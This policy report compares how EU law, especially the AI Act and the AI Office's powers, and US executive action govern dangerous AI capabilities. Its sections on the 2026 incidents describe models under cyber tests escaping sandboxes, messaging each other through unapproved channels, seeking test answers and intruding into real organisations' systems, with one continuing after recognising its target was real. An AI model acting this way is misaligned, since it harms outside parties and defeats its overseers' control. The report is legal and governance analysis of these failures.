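# Who can govern dangerous AI capabilities: national regulators, regional laws and international agreements compared

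## What does governing a dangerous AI capability require?

A dangerous AI capability is something an advanced model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a weapon, attacking computer systems or escaping human control. States try to prevent that harm through laws, agreements and public institutions. To govern a dangerous capability, a public body has to learn that it exists, be able to test it, and have some power to restrict the model or punish its developer. Most of the law written to do this is new. The European Union has been able to enforce its AI Act against makers of general-purpose models (models that can perform many different tasks) only since 2 August 2026, and the US Congress has passed no comparable statute.

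The main concern is frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, places OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of other developers. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Most governments therefore have no leading developer at home, and have to rely on setting conditions on access to their markets or on agreements with the countries that do.

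### Kinds of dangerous capability

Official lists of AI risks overlap but do not quite match. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, and cyber offence, and adds harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Developers also watch for the automation of AI research, which is not on the Commission's list.

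Many fear that a model could give an untrained person expert guidance on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic reported on tests in which its models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operated a computer through its ordinary screen interface. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the finding that the models had at times knowingly supported, "in small ways", efforts toward chemical weapons. This is evidence of willingness to help, but it is harder to test how useful that help would have been to a real weapon-maker.

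The evidence on cyberattacks covers both what models can do and how attackers use them. In April 2026, Anthropic said its new model, Mythos, was so capable at hacking that it would release it only to a small group of trusted organisations (Fortune, 2026). A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from early experiments with generative models to "industrial-scale" use.

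Loss of control means that a model acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer fails to stop it in time. In the leading example, from July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot".

Automated AI research poses a less direct danger. If models do much of the work of building their successors, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can test them, and a flawed model could distort the research meant to catch its flaws. Anthropic said in a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that its staff used the model heavily for coding, data generation and other work while outsiders had only limited access. This example is weaker than the others because heavy use by researchers is still some way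 short of a model doing research without them.

The difference between misuse and malfunction matters for law. A state can address misuse by regulating who gets access to a model and what they do with it. A malfunction can happen without a malicious user, and even before anyone outside the company uses the model.

### Where a state can act

The earliest point at which a state can intervene is the supply of chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised processors, which a small number of firms design and manufacture, so a state can restrict their export or require data centres to report large customers. Chips are easier to police than software because they are physical and countable. But chip controls affect harmless and dangerous models alike, and they do little about chips already sold.

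The next stage is training, when a state can require the developer to give notice of a large training run, assess its risks and protect the resulting model from theft. Nobody yet knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do, so rules at this stage rest on forecasts. The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that duties under the AI Act run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired.

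Another stage is internal use, when a developer uses its own model before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Outsiders see less of this stage than any other, and much of the trouble of 2026 occurred during it. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Much product law takes effect when a company puts a product on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to what the company does before then.

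Release is the natural point for a government to check a model, because the company wants permission that the state can withhold. After release, the government's control depends largely on where the model runs. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, add safeguards or switch the model off, and a government can order it to do any of these.

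A state has less control over a model once its weights are published. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. When OpenAI postponed an open model in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave as one reason that nobody can retract weights once they are out, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). Users can also train the safeguards away. A state can still stop the publisher from distributing the model and prosecute people who misuse it, but it can't recall the copies. Open models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face was already using its own open-source models to contain and reconstruct the July intrusion when OpenAI's staff contacted it, according to OpenAI (2026), so a ban on publishing weights would also make some defensive work harder.

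### The tools, from mild to severe

Disclosure is the lightest requirement. The developer must publish information or give it to an authority, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain facts about it and publish a summary of its training content. Disclosure informs regulators but does not by itself stop a developer from doing anything.

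The strength of a duty to report incidents depends on its deadline and on how it defines an incident. US state laws set deadlines between 24 hours and 15 days, but their definitions are narrow. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) judged that none of the year's escapes from test environments had clearly met these definitions. They also found no US federal law that clearly requires a report.

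A public body with access for testing can examine a model itself, or appoint someone to do so, instead of relying on the developer's word. Several countries have an AI security institute for this work, though these institutes usually cannot block a model. Testing also carries risks. In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cyber evaluation with internet access enabled and some safeguards disabled, and it later identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the scope of the test. Two of these involved an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it and informed the company six days later.

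Under licensing, or approval before release, a company may not sell or use a product until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. This shifts the burden of proof from the state, which under milder tools has to show that a model is dangerous, to the developer, which has to show that it is safe enough and loses money during any delay. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly states that it does not create any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created one anyway, through pressure and export controls.

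Withdrawal takes a model off the market or limits who may use it. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, gained such powers in August 2026. But a company can shut down the offending model and carry on with a similar one, as the researcher Harshvardhan Pandit pointed out to Soares.

Fines come last in the usual ordering. Under the AI Act they can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The ordering is rough, since a few months' exclusion from a large market may cost a developer more than a fine, and a fine does nothing to contain a model that is already out of its developer's control. Fines mainly deter future carelessness by making it expensive.

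All of these tools can exist as binding law, which a court or regulator can enforce, or as soft law, meaning commitments, standards and guidelines that no court can enforce. The White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits, is soft law. So is the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents, although the reporting duty it interprets is binding. In practice the two mix. A company may follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to help show that it complies with the Act, or accept a government's "voluntary" request because it has seen what happened to a competitor.

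### Which models a law covers

Legislators don't want to put these duties on every student project, so they need a test that picks out the models worth worrying about. The most common one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model a simple estimate is close enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training procedure works out how to correct it.

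Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and some US state laws set theirs at 10^26. The example is at 3.6 times the European threshold and 36% of the American one. With the same training data, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26.

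Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts and an auditor can check it afterwards. But it is a poor measure of danger. Better data and algorithms produce the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold covers a different class of model each year. A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, passing on much of its skill with little compute. Some designs use only part of the network for each token. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds. A specialised biological model might need far less compute than a chatbot and be more useful to someone making a weapon.

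The estimate also leaves out what happens after training. OpenAI found that the agents behind the Hugging Face incident had used an unusually large amount of computation on reasoning while they worked, none of which counts as training compute. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in that type of test could drop more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. The model's weights, and therefore its training compute, were the same with and without them.

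Revenue is another possible criterion. It spares small firms the cost of compliance and is easy to verify, but it measures the company rather than the model, so it would miss a little-known laboratory with a dangerous model. Measured capability comes closest to what legislators care about. The US framework of 2026 covers models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones, so its standard rises as the field advances. But someone has to measure those abilities, usually after the model has been built, and a weak test can miss an ability that a determined user would find. A law can combine these criteria, for instance by using compute to decide which developers must measure capability.

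### The incidents of 2026

Several of these difficulties came together in a series of incidents in which models under test entered the computer systems of outside organisations.

The models were taking an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI with reduced safeguards. They found a way onto the internet, shared discoveries with each other through unapproved channels, and searched for the answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of servers in Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. OpenAI concluded that the intrusion had not improved their scores. One of its teams had noticed unapproved messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July had not understood what this meant. The company's system for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system would have raised the alarm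 more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar cases and found six, involving three models, that had reached the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they had no internet access, although a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. One model recognised that its target was real and carried on, while another stopped after reaching the same conclusion. Anthropic at first described the episodes as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure in the model's own conduct. It later identified two recurring alignment issues, one of them biased reasoning, in a reassessment that also disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January 2026,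 according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during tests in May and stopped when it recognised that they were real. The tests, like those in which Anthropic found its first three cases, took place in environments run by Irregular, a firm that assesses models for several developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces most of the incidents to one scenario, in which an invented company shared its name with a real web domain. It puts the rate of such incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. A regulator that supervised only the developers could not have directly observed the test environments, where the fault lay.

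| Developer | Systems entered | When the developer learned of it | Whom it told | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face made on 20 July | Hugging Face and the public, by 21 July; also the EU's AI Office | OpenAI; Fischer and Presta |
| Anthropic | Three organisations, the earliest in April | 24 July, in its own review | Irregular and the organisations from 27 July (one proved hard to reach); the public on 30 July | Anthropic |
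| Google | Three companies, May | Late July, when Irregular says it notified the laboratories | The companies, on an unstated date; the public on 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry | Sabin; Fischer and Presta |

Hugging Face detected its intruder unaided and announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Governments could be just as unaware as companies. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The portal held aggregate figures, and the government said that no personal information had been accessed, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach, by writing to a general public inbox. OpenAI has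 since apologised.

The published cases may be a small part of the total. California sued OpenAI in November, and its complaint alleges that company officials told the state's attorney general of more than 80 losses of control during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information and is assessing their replies.

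## What can the European Union demand, forbid and punish?

The European Union governs advanced models mainly through the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It binds any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so it covers OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the French developer Mistral. The provider, meaning the company that develops a model and markets it under its own name, must assess the model's risks itself, but the Act does not require approval before release. The Commission can then check the provider's work, order changes and impose fines.

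### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act's basic duties apply to every general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Commission allows exceptions that exclude large models that can do only one thing and include small ones that can do many.

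Most of the safety duties apply only to a smaller group, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under the legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk stems from these models' high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of a model's wide reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission describes it more simply as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day or from others with an equivalent impact.

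Under Article 51, a model enters this group if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts, if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Models below the threshold can therefore qualify, which partly answers the complaint that compute is a poor measure of danger. But somebody has to notice such a model, and its developer has little reason to volunteer it. The Commission must also update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it obsolete. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

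A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met" (as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*). Developers plan their compute before they start training, so the Commission should usually hear of a model before it is finished. If a provider doesn't give notice, the Commission can still designate the model once it finds out.

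The provider can argue in its notification that the model should not carry the label, for instance because it is less capable than the leading models despite the compute. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, including while the provider waits for an answer. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the provider.

These rules mostly don't apply to people who modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25. Stripping the safeguards from an open model takes a tiny fraction of that, so whoever does it will almost never have a provider's duties, although other laws may apply to what they do next.

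### What the provider owes

Article 53 sets duties for the providers of all general-purpose models. A provider must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and must give this to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

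Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. A company that publishes the weights of a frontier model therefore has the same documentation duties as one that keeps them private.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. None of these duties sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk or lists capabilities that a model may not have.

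### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into a procedure. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the research organisation Apollo Research, quotes the chapter's main commitment. Signatories agree to assess risks along "the entire model lifecycle" and to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This resembles a licensing rule, except that the developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk, which it must justify, and decides whether its own model meets them.

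Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, which has to describe how they have used it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how they intend to develop it over the next six months. These reports are probably the best view any public authority outside the United States has of what developers do with their models internally. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so signatories have to test for it.

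Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Microsoft signed too. xAI accepted only the safety chapter when the Code opened for signature in 2025, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was among the original signatories.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to Meta as much as to OpenAI. A company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information. The Commission places more trust in signatories and must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Under Article 53, companies can rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Providers that follow that standard will be legally presumed to comply, which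 is stronger protection than the Code offers.

### The AI Office's powers

The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models itself, through the AI Office. Christoph contrasts this with EU data protection law, where 27 national authorities share enforcement and some are understaffed or apply the law inconsistently.

The office's first power, under Article 91, is to demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model, and the office does not have to suspect a violation to use it. It can ask for technical documentation, summaries of training data and the reports that companies write under the Code, and most of what it does later depends on what it receives.

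Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model directly when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. The office may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. This gives it more power than most AI security institutes, which test what developers agree to show them.

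However, access to the model does not necessarily include access to the place where something went wrong. The office's powers apply to providers, so it would have to learn about contractors' test environments, such as those Irregular ran, through the developers.

Article 93 allows the Commission to require a provider to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. In the extreme case, it can require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall takes back what customers already have. The two have nearly the same effect for a model on the developer's own servers, but only withdrawal can have much effect for published weights.

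These orders are also limited geographically. Withdrawing a model from the EU market does not stop the company from running it in the United States, from which an escaped agent could attack European systems just as easily. The threat of losing the European market may still persuade a company to change its conduct everywhere, depending on how much that market is worth to it.

A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments. Before requiring measures, the Commission may open a structured dialogue, and if the provider promises to deal with the risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies offer remedies to end a case without a finding that they broke the law. This helps when a technology is changing fast, because engineers can start on a remedy without waiting for lawyers to settle liability. But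 nobody establishes what the law required, so the next company learns less from the case.

### How large the fines can be

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies whether the provider broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request for information properly, ignored a measure under Article 93 or refused access for an evaluation. In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

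Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for withholding information or denying access as for other violations. Christoph gives a lower maximum for both, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures match a separate penalty in Article 99 for misleading national authorities, which may explain the confusion. A lower fine for refusing information would give a company with something to hide a reason to say nothing.

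The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph calculates a maximum of more than €9 billion. The maximum is based on the previous year's turnover, so for a company whose sales are growing several-fold a year, it is much smaller than current sales would give. The percentage is also lower than the 4% allowed under EU data protection law and the 6% allowed under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

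The Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its defence before imposing a fine. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A fine is therefore likely to come long after the model has become obsolete.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law mainly concerned high-risk AI systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical devices. Its preamble attributes the changes to delays in both the technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance. The Commission had proposed moving the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and the final law did defer them.

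The omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff in using AI. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers of systems built for other purposes must take reasonable measures against such output.

The amendments left the rules for general-purpose models almost unchanged. The threshold, the duties in Article 53 and the fines are the same in the consolidated text, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. Under the original Act, models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 still have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

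The amendments gave the AI Office more to do. Under the proposal that Christoph describes, it alone would supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists new enforcement powers for the office among the changes in the final law. Almost every chatbot from a leading developer runs on that developer's own model, so supervising these systems would be a lot of extra work for the staff who are also supposed to watch for dangerous capabilities.

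### Does the Act cover models in testing or internal use?

The models behind the incidents of 2026 were still being tested when they escaped, and the most important one was never meant for release. The hardest legal question the AI Office has faced so far is whether the AI Act covered these models.

The argument against coverage starts from the fact that the Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the definition of such a model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before release. On a plain reading, these provisions exempt a company's hacking test on a prototype. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must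 remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach, and Stanciuc explains that this is because both companies' incidents happened during tests.

The argument that the Act covers models before release rests on the Commission's view that duties apply throughout a model's life, from the large pre-training run onwards. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) sets out this view, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) devote a section to it. The notification rule also supports the argument, since a duty to tell the Commission about a model that has not yet crossed the threshold would make no sense if the Act applied only after release.

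Pistillo's memorandum shows that this debate mixes up two questions. The first is what a provider must do before release for a model that it will eventually put on the market. For such a model, the Code and Article 55 point clearly to duties during development. The second is whether the Act covers a model that the company never puts on the market. The lifecycle argument does not settle this question, because it assumes a model that the Act already covers.

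*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the intruder in the Hugging Face case as a combination of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a powerful unreleased model. The Commission can fairly claim that OpenAI's duties for GPT-5.6 Sol extended to its internal tests. That claim is harder to make for the unreleased model, which, as Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI itself found to have had the broadest confirmed role in the intrusion.

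The AI Act can still apply to an unreleased model. The Commission's FAQ counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An earlier document, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), describes an exception for purely internal uses that do neither, but not for models with systemic risk. A developer whose staff use an unreleased frontier model to write the code for a commercial chatbot would have trouble arguing that the model is outside the Act.

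Pistillo finds further ways the AI Act could cover internal use in its rules for AI systems, meaning finished tools built on models. The Act applies when a provider puts a system into service for its "own use in the Union", or when people in the EU use a system's output. A company with engineers in Dublin or Paris might meet the first condition without selling anything, but a model used only by researchers in California might meet neither. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage risks from internal use of their frontier models, whereas the AI Act does not explicitly cover internal models or systems.

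Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. This exemption could matter a great deal if developers use unreleased models mainly to build better ones. Pistillo reads "sole purpose" literally, so a model that also helps the legal or personnel department does not qualify. He would treat testing before internal use as exempt and internal use itself as subject to the Act, unless it is purely scientific. This reading makes the provisions consistent, but the Hugging Face prototype could then be exempt, because OpenAI called it a research prototype and it escaped during a test.

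The exemption for testing in Article 2(8) does not extend to testing "in real world conditions". This limit could matter when a model under test breaks into a real company's servers. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

The lifecycle argument is convincing for models that reach customers but much weaker for prototypes that do not. If a prototype shares a pre-training run with a released model, the Commission could treat both as versions of one model. But a company that trains a separate model and keeps it for research has the stronger legal argument, even though that model may be its most dangerous. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans think it could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.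 The Commission could then focus on the obligations OpenAI and Anthropic had as providers of released models. Its guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

Even after a ruling in its favour, the Commission could not have a prototype withdrawn from the market, because the prototype never entered it. The useful orders would be to isolate the prototype properly, monitor it or stop a particular kind of test, and the Commission would have to justify them under its power to demand that a provider reduce risk.

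### When a provider has to report an incident

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat reporting an incident as an admission of wrongdoing. Without that assurance, company lawyers would have good reason to dispute whether an event met the definition of a serious incident before reporting it.

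The definition of a serious incident leaves them room to argue about what counts. According to the compliance guide from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, Article 3(49) covers incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious damage to property or the environment. Breaking into a software company's servers is not on the list, but it might qualify through its consequences, for example if the intruder takes personal data or causes expensive damage. The Commission's guidance and the Code close much of this gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but neither can change the definition in the Act.

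The Code also replaces "undue delay" with fixed deadlines. As published in 2025, it gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July.

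OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that it had to, but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. Their concern is justified, because the definition of a reportable incident depends on harm. A model that escapes and does nothing serious may fall outside it, though a regulator would learn just as much about the developer's safeguards from the escape. When OpenAI's staff saw unapproved messages and internet access in late May, nobody had yet been hurt. A report then would have been more useful than one in July, but the Act probably did not require it.

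A duty to report also cannot reveal incidents the developer has missed. Anthropic did not discover its first three intrusions until it searched its old test runs.

### What the Commission has done so far

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The AI Office used that year to hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it questions providers about their safety practices and asks for improvements. In a statement about its enforcement powers starting in August 2026, the Commission described these talks as "a first tool of choice". It said that they would continue or even intensify, and that it would use its formal powers where dialogue proved insufficient.

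The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, although news reports give different dates. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He adds that companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

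Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. She did not name the recipients but said they included some of the most advanced developers. Others received nothing because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that the EU had demanded information from dozens of companies after a series of incidents. That number probably overstates how many were questioned about dangerous capabilities. Euractiv had reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, and there are far fewer than 30 frontier developers.

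The October date comes from Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's intrusions after it judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. Virkkunen had disclosed this at a summit in Dublin. The topics she listed there (security, external evaluation and monitoring) match those of the August letters, so she may partly have been describing the same requests. But Stanciuc, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes narrower October requests about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. Most likely, the AI Office sent general requests in August and specific ones in October.

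The August letters were also fairly mild. Each was titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and only then does the company risk a fine for not answering. Article 101 does not distinguish between first and second requests, so this seems to be a matter of procedure.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. They had not begun by 6 December. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission is not publicly known to have used its powers to evaluate a model or require measures, and it has announced no fines under these rules.

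If investigations open, timing may give both companies a defence. The intrusions took place before 2 August 2026. The duties already bound the companies then, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. No case has tested whether the Commission can punish conduct from that period. It would have a stronger case against anything that continued into August, such as inadequate risk assessments or misleading answers to its letters.

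### Is the AI Office too small?

Christoph calls the office significantly under-resourced for its mandate. He writes that the unit supervising models with systemic risk is small, and that the pool of outside experts who could evaluate a frontier model is even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That recommendation assumes the office will use all its powers, which it has not yet tried to do.

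The Commission's preference for dialogue makes sense because its AI Office is small. A conversation with a developer's safety team can cover more topics than a legal request, and the company can change a practice within weeks, while a contested case could take years. Providers may also say more when they do not expect a fine. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion before the office could punish it for staying silent.

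But dialogue depends on what the company knows and chooses to mention. The Commission had been talking to providers for nearly a year when the summer's incidents came to light, and nothing public suggests that those talks had revealed OpenAI's failure to run its monitoring system on the tests. If Euronews is right that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, the Commission reached the limits of dialogue within months. The talks are also confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a provider has improved its safeguards or merely described them well. The office has since opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and companies that build on the models, which Mätzler lists along with the appointment of a lead scientific adviser. Whistleblowers may be the office's best chance of learning about a model that a company never releases.

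The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act suggests that a slow start does not rule out later action. According to Christoph, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect in 2023, and against several other platforms later, but fined nobody in the first year. An AI Act investigation in December or January would roughly match that pace. But the team behind those cases was larger and had years of experience in competition law.

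The shortage of staff matters most for evaluations. A few officials can send letters to 30 companies, but testing a frontier model for biological or cyber capabilities takes weeks of work, secure computers and specialists, whom the developers are also trying to hire. Until the office has carried out an evaluation under Article 92, providers have little reason to believe it can check their answers.

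## How has the US federal government restricted models without a licensing law?

No US statute expressly lets a federal agency inspect a frontier model, set conditions on its release or fine its developer for poor safeguards. But one evening in June 2026, the Commerce Department's use of export-control law caused Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, which is more than the EU's AI Office has done so far. Congress wrote that law to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. The White House has also set up a review of new models before release, which is formally voluntary for companies.

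### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defending government computers, but Section 3 deals with frontier models.

The order requires a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". As the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, the order does not define the term itself. A developer can calculate whether it has passed the EU's compute threshold, but it has to ask the government whether the American order covers its model. The American test comes closer to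 measuring danger than the compute threshold does, but it covers only cyber operations, so a model that is mediocre at hacking and excellent at designing pathogens could fall outside it.

Section 3 also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies as covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom it can choose together with the government. The public may wait longer. Earlier drafts of the order asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

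Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops agencies from claiming a licensing power under section 3, but it does not limit the powers they already have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

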